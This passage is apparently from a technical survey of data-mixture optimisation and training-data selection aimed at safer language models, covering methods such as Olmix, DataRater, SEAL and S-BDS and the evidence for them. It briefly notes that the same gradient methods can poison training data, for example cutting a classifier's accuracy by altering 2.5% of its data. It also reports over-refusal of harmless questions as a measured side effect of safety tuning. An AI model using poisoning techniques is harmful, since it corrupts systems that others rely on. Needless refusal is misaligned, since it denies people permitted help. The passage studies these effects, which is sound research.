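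The choice of trial mixtures also matters. Most methods draw them at random around the natural proportions, which are each source's share of the available data. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, show that this works poorly with many sources. With 288 sources, random mixtures were so alike that scores on a commonsense benchmark varied only a fifth as much as under their own scheme, and no function fitted well. Their scheme sets each source either to zero or to the largest share the developer allows, with at most one source in between. A straight-line function then works about as well as the best alternative. The same problem could easily arise with safety data, because its natural share is usually tiny. If every trial mixture contains less than 1% safety data, the trials provide almost no evidence about the effect of using 10%.

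Since a linear optimum lies at a corner, the limits the developer sets largely determine the answer. When Baniecki and colleagues optimised 24 web topics for the commonsense benchmark, four topics went to their limits: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A developer trying to improve a chatbot's common sense might not expect adult content to be included, but the objective did not penalise it.

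### Convex minimisation and Bayesian optimisation

*MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on each source, using little compute, instead of training models on trial mixtures. It runs every model over a target dataset, such as exam questions with their answers, and then finds the weighted blend of the models' predicted probabilities that makes the target text most likely. The weights of that blend become the proportions of the mixture.

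For example, suppose model A gives half of the target tokens a probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.1, while model B gives the same two halves 0.1 and 0.2. The best blend puts a weight of about 0.83 on A. Finding this weight is a convex problem, so a search that keeps lowering the loss won't get stuck at a worse blend.

MixMin relies on the ideal predictor for a mixture of sources being the same mixture of the ideal predictors for each source. This holds if the loss is cross-entropy (the usual training loss) or squared error, if the models are close to ideal, and if the sources do not differ in their inputs. Pretraining meets the last condition because the model predicts all of the text, with no separate input. Fine-tuning on prompts and responses often doesn't. If harmful requests appear only in the safety data, a model trained on the general data has no sound basis for predicting the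 responses, but the blend gives its predictions the same weight on those requests as on any others. The goal also has to be a loss on some text, so MixMin can't optimise an attack success rate directly.

MixMin lowered the loss of a 410-million-parameter model on four target datasets by 1% to 5%, and finding the mixture took 0.15% of the compute of the final run. The low-compute models used to find the mixture were far from ideal, and Thudi and colleagues leave open why the method works so well with them.

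Bayesian optimisation chooses trial mixtures one at a time. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for every mixture, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the mixtures already tried. The next trial is a mixture with a good predicted score or a large uncertainty. The method assumes that similar mixtures give similar scores but does not fix the shape of the curve in advance. That assumption would hold less well for a safety measure if the model switched from complying to refusing within a narrow range of s.

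One version also chooses the model size for each trial, starting with mostly small models and moving to large ones as the search narrows. On fine-tuning data for a 7-billion-parameter model, it found its best mixture with a speed-up of more than 500% over RegMix, though the average scores being compared ranged from about 0.589 to 0.594. *Data Mixture Optimization* also lets the search choose the number of training steps.

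### Whether the search beats equal shares

All of these methods have to justify their cost against sampling every source equally, which needs no trial runs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AIOLI*, made this comparison with models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources such as code, books and scientific papers. They tested five existing approaches:

- Grid search trains on ten mixtures and keeps the best.
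- Data Mixing Laws fits the exponential function to ten runs.
- Skill-It trains a model on each source alone to measure how the sources affect one another.
- DoReMi trains a reference model on equal shares, then trains a second model while raising the weight of any source on which it lags behind the reference. The average weights from that second run become the mixture.
- DoGE raises the weight of sources whose training updates also reduce the loss on the others.

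The table compares each method's perplexity with that of equal sampling. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Equal sampling had perplexities between 16.5 and 47.2.

| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations improved, out of 6 | Worst change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 10 | 4 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 10 | 4 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per source | 5 | +0.55 |
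| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.20 |

None of the five earlier methods won on all six combinations, although Skill-It came close and had the largest single gain. Chen, Hu and colleagues found that the functions behind these methods have the right form. Fitted to a full sweep of training runs, the exponential function explained 99% of the variation in loss. The problem was the parameter values the methods used. DoReMi, for instance, in effect assumes that training on one source never changes the loss on another.

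The paper's method, Aioli, estimates those numbers during the main run. It trains for short stretches on almost pure samples of each source, records how every loss changes, and adjusts the proportions accordingly. It beat equal sampling every time, but only by 0.27 points of perplexity on average.

Equal sampling had an advantage in this comparison because the goal was the average loss over the same sources. It is a weaker baseline for other goals. With 24 web topics and one safety source, equal sampling would make the safety data 4% of the mixture only because there are 25 sources.

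Olmix instead aims to reduce the loss on correct answers to 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering. In a test with 64 sources, its best mixtures improved that loss by 12.2% over the natural proportions, using 832 small runs. A version that kept the old proportions among sources that had not changed since the last search improved it by 11.6% with 216 runs. One of the optimised mixtures reached the final score of the natural proportions in a third of the training steps. These gains are much larger than Aioli's, but the baseline is natural proportions instead of equal shares, and the two studies measure different things.

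*Olmix* also contains an example of over-optimisation. It compared the exact minimum of the fitted function with a solution that was penalised for straying from the natural proportions. The exact minimum necessarily had the better predicted score, but models of 1 billion parameters did better when trained on the penalised mixture. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the fitted function and in the step from small models to larger ones. Stopping short of the predicted optimum is an easy safeguard against such errors, and there seems to be no reason to expect a safety measure to need it less.

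By 2026 teams were using the procedure on a very large scale. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source Marin project sorted its data into 200 groups, using 40 topics and five quality bands. The team then did just over 1,000 small training runs, well above the 603 that the Olmix rule of thumb gives, and fitted a regression to predict benchmark performance from the groups' weights. Marin's use of the method indicates that a serious project trusts it, but a full-size comparison with a simple mixture would be stronger evidence that it works.

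### From a small model to a large one

There is fairly good evidence that capability rankings of mixtures carry over from small models to larger ones. *Domain2Vec* (2025) mixed two sources in different proportions and found that the order of the mixtures hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters when the validation text stayed the same, but changed a lot when the validation text differed. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained pairs of small and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and found a rank correlation of about 0.9 when the small model had at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 when it had 1 million. *MergeMix* (2026), which uses merged models in place of trial runs, found that a midtraining mixture chosen for an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion.

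A developer needs to know which of the best few mixtures is the best, and a rank correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the predictions will identify it. Much of that correlation can come from separating poor mixtures from decent ones. The K2 Team's forecast reversed the order of its three candidates, which shows that the ranking at the top can change.

The best proportions also change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that larger models do best with more knowledge-heavy text and less mathematics and code. One response is to include model size in the fitted function. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fits such a function to small runs only and uses it to predict the best mixture at a larger, untried scale. That mixture beat the one that was best for the small models. Xu and colleagues describe a similar approach,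 AutoScale, which models how the best mixture changes with the amount of training data. They caution that no such method is guaranteed to transfer outside the range it sampled.

Trial runs that are too short can also lead to a poor mixture. When Chen, Hu and colleagues gave each method data from short runs only, the mixture from Data Mixing Laws reached a perplexity of 37.7 on their largest combination of sources, compared with 26.4 for equal sampling.

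*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason short trial runs can lead to the wrong proportions, which matters especially for safety data because it is usually scarce. If a source contains n tokens and has share h in a run of T tokens, the model trains on it T·h/n times. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of safety text and is considering a share of 10%. A trial run of 3 billion tokens uses less than a third of that text once, while a full run of 1 trillion tokens uses all of it 100 times. Earlier work cited in the paper found that repeated text is about as useful as new text for up to four passes and loses value after that. Choosing proportions from a short trial therefore tends to give a scarce source far too large a share.

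Zhou and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the sources by the same factor as the run, so that the trial repeats the data as many times as the full run does. They tested this on models of 1.17 billion parameters, trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles mixed with web text. For a single set of trials at one-sixteenth of the full length, the correction reduced the error in the predicted best share from 85 percentage points to 10. But it increased the error from 25 points to 55 for models of 30 million parameters, the size that Olmix uses for its trials. They also kept the model size fixed between the trial and the full run, so their results don't show how well the correction works when both the model and the run shrink.

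The settings of a small training run can change which dataset looks best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing pretraining data, including different mixtures. A slight change in the learning rate (the size of each training update) could reverse the ranking of two datasets. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, and a team will tune the large run to whichever dataset it picks, so a comparison at one fixed rate can favour the wrong one. The paper's solution is to train the small models at a very low learning rate. The resulting models are poor, but their ranking of the datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from fully tuned models of 1 billion parameters. At a low rate, the ranking depends on whether each update moves the model in a helpful direction, because side effects that grow with the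 square of the learning rate become negligible.

### From lower loss to safer behaviour

Nearly all of these studies predict a loss, because small models get many benchmark questions wrong whatever their training data, while the probability they give to the right answer still changes smoothly. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law* notes that validation loss does not always agree with benchmark accuracy. MixMin improved the loss on all its targets but improved accuracy only in most cases. As in the medical example, a model with a low loss on approved answers may still behave unsafely.

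Researchers developed these methods to improve capability, and published uses of them on a safety measure are hard to find. The nearest case is *No Safe Dose* (2026), which trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe content and fitted a curve to predict the share of unsafe outputs. Across seven conditions, the curve explained 94% of the variation. With 1.2% unsafe training images, 20.6% of the outputs were unsafe. The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Models trained on 1 million and 8 million images behaved alike, which is encouraging for small trials, but a model trained on only 100,000 images produced significantly more unsafe output. Because the curve rises throughout, the best share of unsafe images is zero and there is nothing to optimise. It is harder to find a share of safety data that doesn't reduce helpfulness too much.

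For language models, researchers must also choose which safety measure to fit. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compares models trained the same way on four pretraining datasets. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Pretraining dataset | ToxiGen | Do-Not-Answer | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 8.1 | 28.2 | 86.9 |
| Comma | 9.0 | 24.7 | 92.1 |
| CommonCorpus | 12.8 | 21.6 | 70.6 |
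| Nemotron | 10.2 | 21.0 | 85.8 |

The MixtureVitae data gives the best result on the first test and the worst on the second. CommonCorpus is worst on the first and clearly best on the third. A search over mixtures of these four datasets would probably favour different proportions depending on which test it used. An average of the three tests would mostly reflect AdvBench, where the differences are largest.

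A more basic problem is that the small model may barely show the behaviour being measured. A model with 30 million parameters can't explain how to make a weapon, whatever its training data, and it may not write a coherent refusal either. Suppose its attack success rate is 1% with one mixture and 0.5% with another. On 500 prompts, that is five harmful answers versus two or three. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a regression on such scores would fit mostly noise.

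If the small runs show a signal that is too weak, the recommended share of safety data will be too low. In the worked example, suppose that safety data affects the small model only a twentieth as much, so that its safety loss is 1.5 + 0.05·exp(−6s). Minimising the sum now gives s ≈ 0.15 instead of 0.49. If the developer used that share for the large model, whose safety loss still follows the original curve, its safety loss would be 1.90 instead of 1.55. This error could occur even if the small runs ranked every mixture correctly for small models.

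How serious this is depends on the size of the trial models. In *DATE-LM* (2025), including a small proportion of unsafe examples in the training data raised the attack success rate on one set of toxic prompts from 4.7% to 9.3% in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 32.0% to 40.7% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the rate rose by 5.4 percentage points in the Pythia model and 4.0 in the Llama model. The models come from different families, but the effect is at least visible at 1 billion parameters. Most of the trial runs described above used models 10 to 60 times smaller than that.

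In fine-tuning, a developer can avoid this problem by running the trials on the actual model with less data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025) do this in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, because they doubt that proportions from a small model suit a large one that may have had different pretraining. They vary the amount of each kind of data in small fine-tuning runs, fit a curve for each, and extrapolate to the full amount. On instruction-following, mathematics and code, the loss on each kind of data was on average only 0.66% above the lowest that a grid search found for that kind. The best proportions still changed with the amount of data, so the method still depends on extrapolating from less data to more, though not from a small model to a large one.

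## Replacing yes-or-no data selection with adjustable weights

Small trial runs can be used to choose a few dozen source proportions, but not to choose which individual examples to keep, because n candidates have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Thirty candidates have about a billion, and the 25,000 candidates in the medical study have a number with more than 7,500 digits. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding the best subset is NP-hard even for linear models, so no known method is fast in every case.

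Continuous relaxation replaces the yes-or-no choice about each training example with an adjustable weight. Suppose a model's output is the weighted mean of three training examples with the values 0, 1 and 4, and the safety target is an output of 3. With equal weights, the output is 1.67 and the squared error is 1.78. Because the error changes smoothly with the weights, we can use calculus to find the effect of a small change to each one. Adding weight to the 4 reduces the error, adding weight to the 1 increases it a little, and adding weight to the 0 increases it more. Repeated small steps can bring the error to zero, for example with the weights (0, 1/3, 2/3).

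The data weights affect a real model's behaviour only through training, so choosing them is again the bilevel problem, with one weight for each example. The outer goal is a low loss on a trusted validation set, such as a collection of safe answers.

The approximation that takes the least compute covers only one training step. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i, and v the gradient of the validation loss. A step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η(w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ), so raising wᵢ lowers the validation loss at a rate of η times the dot product gᵢ·v. This product is large when training on example i also lowers the validation loss.

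If the weights have to sum to one, an example can gain weight only if others lose it. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, show that an example gains weight only if its gᵢ·v is above the current weighted average. As the examples with the highest products gain weight, that average rises and the others lose weight. If the products never changed, a single example would get all the weight. In practice, an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, which limits the effect. Still, when the team weighted synthetic images, the top example in a batch of 64 or 256 took between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight. The plain method did no better than training without selection. Larger batches and more informative inputs to the weighting network together produced an average gain of 5.49%.

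### Gradients through a whole training run

Looking one step ahead can miss effects of an example that appear only after thousands of steps. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute a metagradient, the gradient of a measure on the finished model with respect to choices made before training. Automatic differentiation can compute this by working backwards through the training run, but it needs the model's state at every step, and storing all these states takes too much memory.

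The REPLAY algorithm saves a few training states and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of the training with the same data order and random choices. It splits the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment in the same way. For T steps, the number of saved states grows in proportion to k·log_k(T), and the training work is equivalent to 1 + log_k(T) runs. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, REPLAY needs about 30 saved states and the work of four runs. Differentiation adds more work, because a backward pass through a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

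Even an exact metagradient can be useless. On standard training routines, the team often got infinite values because a tiny change in the set-up had erratic effects on the result. They therefore measure "metasmoothness" by training a model three times, changing the set-up by the same small amount between runs, and checking whether each parameter shifts in the same direction both times. For a small image classifier, widening the layers and scaling down the final output made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. A developer who wants to optimise data this way may therefore have to change the training method first.

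To select data, Engstrom and colleagues keep a whole-number count of the copies of each example in the training set. They use the metagradient to estimate whether slightly more of each example would help. The algorithm then raises or lowers a random fraction of the counts by one and trains again. The counts stay whole, so they don't need rounding at the end. Repeating examples can also produce results that a subset can't. In the three-example model, one copy of the 1 and two copies of the 4 give an output of exactly 3.

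On instruction data for a 2-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5%, and on a reasoning test from 35.2% to 36.7%. LESS, which ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of target examples, reached 41.8% and 35.2% on the same tests. The team also saw signs of overfitting after tuning 270,679 counts against a handful of target examples.

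The measure has to be differentiable, so a developer can't apply the method directly to an attack success rate and must use a measure such as the loss on safe answers. The gradients work just as well for a harmful objective. The same technique cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of its training data. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) extends the idea by training a generator to write new training examples for a chosen objective.

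### Scoring text with a network

A separate count for each example is no help with text that arrives later. Calian and colleagues instead train a network, the DataRater, to read a piece of text and give it a score φ. Within each training batch, a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight of example i = exp(φᵢ) / (exp(φ₁) + … + exp(φₙ)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The DataRater has 50 million parameters and learns from metagradients computed through two training steps of language models with 400 million parameters. It is trained to lower the language models' loss on held-out text from the same dataset.

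To filter data for a new model, the team rounded the weights by dropping the lowest-scoring part of each batch. They chose how much to drop by comparing the validation losses of small models trained at five discard rates, which tests the rounded choice directly. The best rate was 10% for C4, a carefully cleaned web dataset, 50% for a less filtered version of it, and 75% for the Pile, the least filtered of the three. These rates remained best for models of up to 1 billion parameters. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results and saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match an unfiltered model. That figure excludes training the DataRater, which takes about 58% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run, so the method saves compute overall mainly when several models use the filtered data.

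Much of the text the DataRater rated lowest was plainly poor, such as text with scanning errors or broken encodings. It also gave low ratings to text in other languages, since the Pile is over 97% English. Those ratings are reasonable for predicting more of the Pile, but a model may need such text to recognise a harmful request in another language. Calian and colleagues warn that a DataRater can amplify biases in its held-out data. This would also happen with a set of safe answers, because the network would not be trained to keep examples that help only with risks the set leaves out.

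### The cost of rounding

A fixed subset takes less compute to train on than a weighted dataset and is easier to inspect and share, so most methods round the weights at the end. Rounding can undo much of the optimisation's gains. In the three-example model, keeping only weights above one half turns (0, 1/3, 2/3) into {4}, with an error of 1. Keeping the two largest weights instead gives the best subset, {1, 4}, whose mean of 2.5 has an error of 0.25. But the weights (1/4, 0, 3/4) also give an output of exactly 3, and keeping the two largest of those selects {0, 4}, with an error of 1. The relaxed error is zero for both sets of weights, so the developer can't use it to predict which will round well.

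*NADS* (2026), a selection method meant to limit forgetting during fine-tuning, has a bound on the gap between the relaxed and rounded objectives. One part of the bound grows with the total distance between the weights and their rounded version. In the example, if the kept examples share the weight equally, this distance is 2/3 for {4} and 1/3 for {1, 4}.

A better relaxed solution can also round to a worse subset. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) compares two relaxed solvers on six cases. One had the higher relaxed objective in all six, but after rounding, its subset was better in one case, tied in two and worse in three. As a safeguard, the paper also runs a simpler selection method and keeps whichever subset scores better. For training data, comparing the subsets means training a model on each, which is feasible in fine-tuning.

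Source proportions avoid the problem because a developer can use them directly as sampling rates. A share of one third means drawing from that source a third of the time. Example weights can also be used directly, as sampling probabilities or as multipliers on the loss. A developer who doesn't need a fixed subset therefore has little reason to round.

*Probabilistic Multi-Source Data Selection via Learnable Categorical Priors* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to turn adjustable weights back into a yes-or-no selection for developers who need one. An earlier approach gives each example an independent probability of selection, so a random draw can exceed the size limit. The new method gives each source one probability distribution over its examples, plus an option to pick nothing, and draws from it as many times as the limit allows, so the result never exceeds the limit. The relaxed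 objective is the average loss over such draws, so drawing a subset does not increase the loss on average.

The subset can still be poor. Suppose the limit in the three-example model is two draws. The best distribution puts 5/6 on the 4 and 1/6 on the 1, with an average error of 0.875. Two draws produce {1, 4} only 28% of the time and usually pick the 4 twice. Rounding adds no error on average, but the relaxed solution is already much worse than the best subset. Drawing five subsets and keeping the best would find {1, 4} about 80% of the time.

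Cai and colleagues also prove that the expected reduction in loss is at least a fraction a²/(b + b(1 − a) + a²) of the best possible reduction, apart from an error that shrinks the longer the algorithm runs. The numbers a and b describe how the benefits of single examples add up. If examples have diminishing returns, both equal 1 and the fraction is one half. With a = 0.5 and b = 2, it is only 8%. The experiments use small image datasets and include no safety measure. On the hardest continual-learning test, the method reached 16.70% accuracy, compared with 15.49% for the next best method.

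Better optimisation also can't make up for information missing from the data. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) proves that even when a pool contains a subset that would produce an accurate model, no selector can reliably find such a subset using the pool and a validation set of comparable size. This is a worst-case result, so a selector may still do well on a particular dataset.

### SEAL's safety-guided selector

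*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the bilevel problem to safety. It uses a set of safe examples and a pool of candidates, some harmful, that is similar in size or larger. Each candidate i has an adjustable number ωᵢ, and a softmax turns these numbers into weights pᵢ that sum to one. The aim is to find weights that give a model trained on the weighted candidates a low loss on the safe examples.

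Solving the inner training problem for every set of weights would take too long, so SEAL replaces it with a penalty. Write S(θ) for the average loss on the safe examples, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on candidate i, and F(θ, p) for the weighted loss on all the candidates, p₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + pₙℓₙ(θ). Up to a scaling constant, the method minimises

(1 − γ)·S(θ) + γ·[F(θ, p) − min F(θ′, p)],

where the minimum is over all models θ′ and γ lies between 0 and 1. The bracket is zero when θ solves the inner problem and positive otherwise.

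The gradient of that minimum requires a second model, θ̂, trained only on the weighted candidates. For a sampled candidate j, the update is

ω ← ω − α·[ℓⱼ(θ) − ℓⱼ(θ̂)]·∇pⱼ(ω),

where α is a step size. The first model learns from the safe examples as well as the candidates. If it predicts candidate j much worse than the second model does, then the candidate probably conflicts with the safe examples, and its weight falls.

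A second language model takes a lot of memory, so SEAL has a cheaper version. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every candidate almost perfectly. The minimum of F is then close to zero whatever the weights are, its gradient disappears, and the update becomes

ω ← ω − α·ℓⱼ(θ)·∇pⱼ(ω).

This near-zero-loss approximation removes a useful correction. Suppose a harmful answer has a loss of 2.5 under the first model and 1.5 under the second, while a safe answer about a rare disease has losses of 2.5 and 2.4. The full update penalises the harmful answer ten times as strongly. The approximate update doesn't distinguish answers that are hard to predict because they are unsafe from those that are hard to predict because they are unusual, so it treats the two alike.

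Shen and colleagues justify the assumption for cases where training updates all of a model's parameters. But they also use the lower-compute version with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. The assumption is less well justified for LoRA, and with either method, a few passes over free-form text rarely bring the loss near zero.

The finished selector ranks the candidates and keeps a fixed percentage. The table shows results for Merlinite, a 7-billion-parameter model. Gains are measured in win rate, the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to that of a model trained on all the data. The selectors were trained using two smaller models, Phi-3 and Pythia.

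| Data kept | Method | Safety gain (points) | Ordinary-task gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| 80% | SEAL with Pythia | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | Random | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | SEAL with Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | SEAL with Pythia | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| 20% | Random | 15.2 | 2.9 |

At 80%, SEAL is clearly better than random selection. At 20%, random selection is just as good for safety and takes 3 hours instead of at least 17, while SEAL scores at most slightly better on ordinary tasks. As in the medical study, shorter training may explain much of random selection's gain.

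The test was also fairly easy. The candidates were 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially unsafe conversations from another source, and the "safe" examples also came from SlimOrca. A selector could succeed by recognising SlimOrca, without learning anything general about safety. The share of candidates kept, 80%, was also almost exactly the share of ordinary examples. When all the candidates were benign, SEAL beat training on everything by an average of 1.48 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

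Later methods build on the same framework. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a penalty method to choose a single safety example for repairing a fine-tuned model. In *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the selector also chooses which safety examples to compare the candidates with, and updates that choice during training. Across three seeds, its average safety win rate was at least 5.10 points above the strongest baseline, with SEAL among those compared. The method also adds a safety gradient to each training update, so the gain doesn't come from selection alone.

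### The medical study's selector

The selector in the medical study, Scalable Bilevel Data Selection (S-BDS), adds one term to the lower-compute version of SEAL. Shi and colleagues added the term because SEAL's weights can concentrate on a few examples. This can happen because, once the minimum drops out of the objective, the weights appear only in the weighted average of the losses, γ·(p₁ℓ₁ + … + pₙℓₙ). With the losses held fixed, this average is lowest when all the weight goes to the single example with the lowest loss. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) analyses a similar competition in ScaleBiO, a related method that uses a weighted average to compare each example's loss under two models.

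Concentration of weight on a few examples matters even though S-BDS uses the weights only to rank examples. The gradient of a softmax weight is proportional to the weight, so a weight that falls close to zero almost stops changing. Early noise can then determine the ranking of most of the pool, which is a problem because S-BDS has to identify the worst fifth.

The extra term is λ·(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ), which is λ times the negative entropy of the weights. This term is lowest when all the weights are equal. If the losses are fixed, the best weights are proportional to exp(−γℓᵢ/λ), so they fall gradually as the loss rises. The table shows the share of the total weight that went to the top-ranked examples. It gives the effective sample size as a share of the pool, where the effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would spread the weight as widely.

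| Selector and candidates | Top 1% | Top 5% | Top 20% | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
| SEAL, SlimOrca mix | 14.4% | 42.2% | 64.2% | 20.6% |
| S-BDS, SlimOrca mix | 3.6% | 13.5% | 36.6% | 78.3% |
| S-BDS, medical (Llama) | 2.2% | 9.1% | 30.0% | 91.4% |

The term clearly spreads out the weights, but that doesn't show that the ranking is better. With fixed losses, the formula ranks examples by loss whatever the value of λ, so the term can only help the optimiser reach that ranking. The team set λ to 1 and γ to at most 0.06, so one extra unit of loss should reduce an example's weight by only about 6%. The reported medical weights vary much more than that, so they probably also reflect noise or the selector's starting values.

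The small γ also means that the model that ranks the candidates learns almost entirely from the clinician-reviewed answers. S-BDS is therefore close to the much simpler procedure of fine-tuning a model on those answers and dropping the candidates it predicts worst. None of the comparison methods does this, so it isn't clear how much the bilevel optimisation adds.

In the main comparison, every selector kept 20,000 of the 25,000 candidates. DSIR, one of the baselines, favours candidates whose word sequences resemble those in the reviewed answers.

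| Method | Safe rate, Llama | Safe rate, Qwen | Health score, Llama | Health score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 57.30 | 79.83 | 15.10 | 30.78 |
| Random | 62.88 | 81.76 | 14.58 | 31.23 |
| DSIR | 62.66 | 81.33 | 16.99 | 32.42 |
| LESS | 63.09 | 81.97 | 16.45 | 31.34 |
| SEAL | 64.67 | 82.62 | 18.85 | 31.32 |
| S-BDS | 69.31 | 85.62 | 19.04 | 31.78 |

S-BDS has the highest safe rate on both models, without a loss in health score. Random selection achieves nearly half of S-BDS's gain on Llama and a third on Qwen. S-BDS leads random selection by 6.4 points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen. If the two sets of answers were independent, these leads would be about 2.1 and 1.6 times the sampling error. The real error may be smaller because both methods were tested on the same questions, but with only one training seed, the variation between runs is unknown. Some real benefit is likely,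 since S-BDS leads on both models. The evidence for the entropy term is weaker because it rests on the smaller lead over SEAL.

The way the team built the pool made the task easier. It combined 20,000 answers that a language model had rewritten for safety with 5,000 original answers that the same model had graded as high-risk, so keeping 80% was exactly right. A developer with real data wouldn't know the correct share. The reviewed answers that guided the selector were also rewritten by that model with the same instructions, so a selector could do well by recognising the model's style. However, DSIR should be good at noticing such a style, and it did no better than random selection, which is some evidence against this explanation. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on only the 20,000 rewritten answers, which would show how well a perfect filter could do.

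All the methods drew on the same pool, so the overlap between the rewriting instructions and the benchmark's risk categories probably inflates their safe rates more than it inflates the differences between methods. The overlap could still favour S-BDS if its selector kept more of the rewritten answers than the other methods did.

To check the judge model, two clinicians independently labelled each of the 480 responses without knowing which model or method had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. After allowing for chance, agreement between the judge and the clinicians was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which supports the safe rate as a rough measure. The safe rate is less helpful for separating the top two methods, S-BDS and SEAL. The judge agreed with the clinicians on 90.0% of S-BDS responses and 95.0% of SEAL responses on Llama, and on 85.0% and 92.5% on Qwen. With 40 responses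 in each group, these gaps are only two or three responses, and the judge's errors could raise or lower the safe rate. But the gaps are as large as S-BDS's lead over SEAL.

Neither the method comparison nor the sweep of ρ includes the original chat models. The results therefore show that S-BDS produces safer models than other ways of fine-tuning on this data, but not whether those models are as safe as the originals.

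Llama's safe rate rose from 37.98 to 74.68 in the sweep, and the health score peaked at ρ = 0.5, but these results test the data more than the selector. The safety-oriented set stayed the same throughout, with all 25,000 reviewed answers and the 20,000 that S-BDS had selected. The team didn't repeat the sweep with a random 20,000 in place of the selected ones. Training on unscreened answers alone gave a safe rate of 37.98, while training on the candidate pool, four-fifths of which had been rewritten, gave 57.30 without any selection. The two runs used different questions and amounts of data, but the 19-point difference is larger than the 12 points that S-BDS added. In this study, rewriting the answers probably improved the safe rate more than selecting among them did.

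## Fine-tuning experiments that vary the share of safety data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can train several models, each with a different amount of safety data, and compare them. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, two LLaMA and one Falcon. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

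In a manual check, the smaller LLaMA model, fine-tuned without safety examples, responded unsafely to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, roughly 2% to 5% of the training data, made its responses much less harmful. With 2,000 examples, or 9%, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions, including one about killing weeds in a garden.

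Standard capability tests didn't detect this. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was 77.16% with no safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000. A judge model preferred the safety-tuned model's answers to those of a reference model 33% of the time, up from 30%.

Safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, gave less protection against harmful instructions than the same requests phrased as instructions. The model that scored harm was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke harm, and it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. The team also trained a second version on helpful answers, and its scores showed the same pattern of results, which makes the main result more credible. The team didn't test jailbreaks.

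### Safety data that makes a model less safe

Zhang and colleagues found that adding safety data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including school mathematics, translation and coding, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks.

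| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 19.06 | 78.75 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.23 | 50.08 | 88.31 |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.70 | 12.29 | 62.43 |
| Aegis, random | 7.50 | 13.77 | 37.77 |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.31 | 4.64 | 29.96 |

Randomly chosen BeaverTails examples made all three models less safe, while Aegis examples chosen the same way made them safer. One likely reason is that some BeaverTails answers comply with the harmful request. When asked how to slip an insect into someone's food, the model refused before fine-tuning, but the BeaverTails answer starts to explain how to get a friend to eat one, so training on it weakens a refusal the model already had. When the team varied the share of safety data on the mathematics task, more BeaverTails data reduced safety. A small amount of Aegis data improved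 safety a lot, but larger amounts sometimes undid part of the gain. Over-refusal generally rose as attack success fell.

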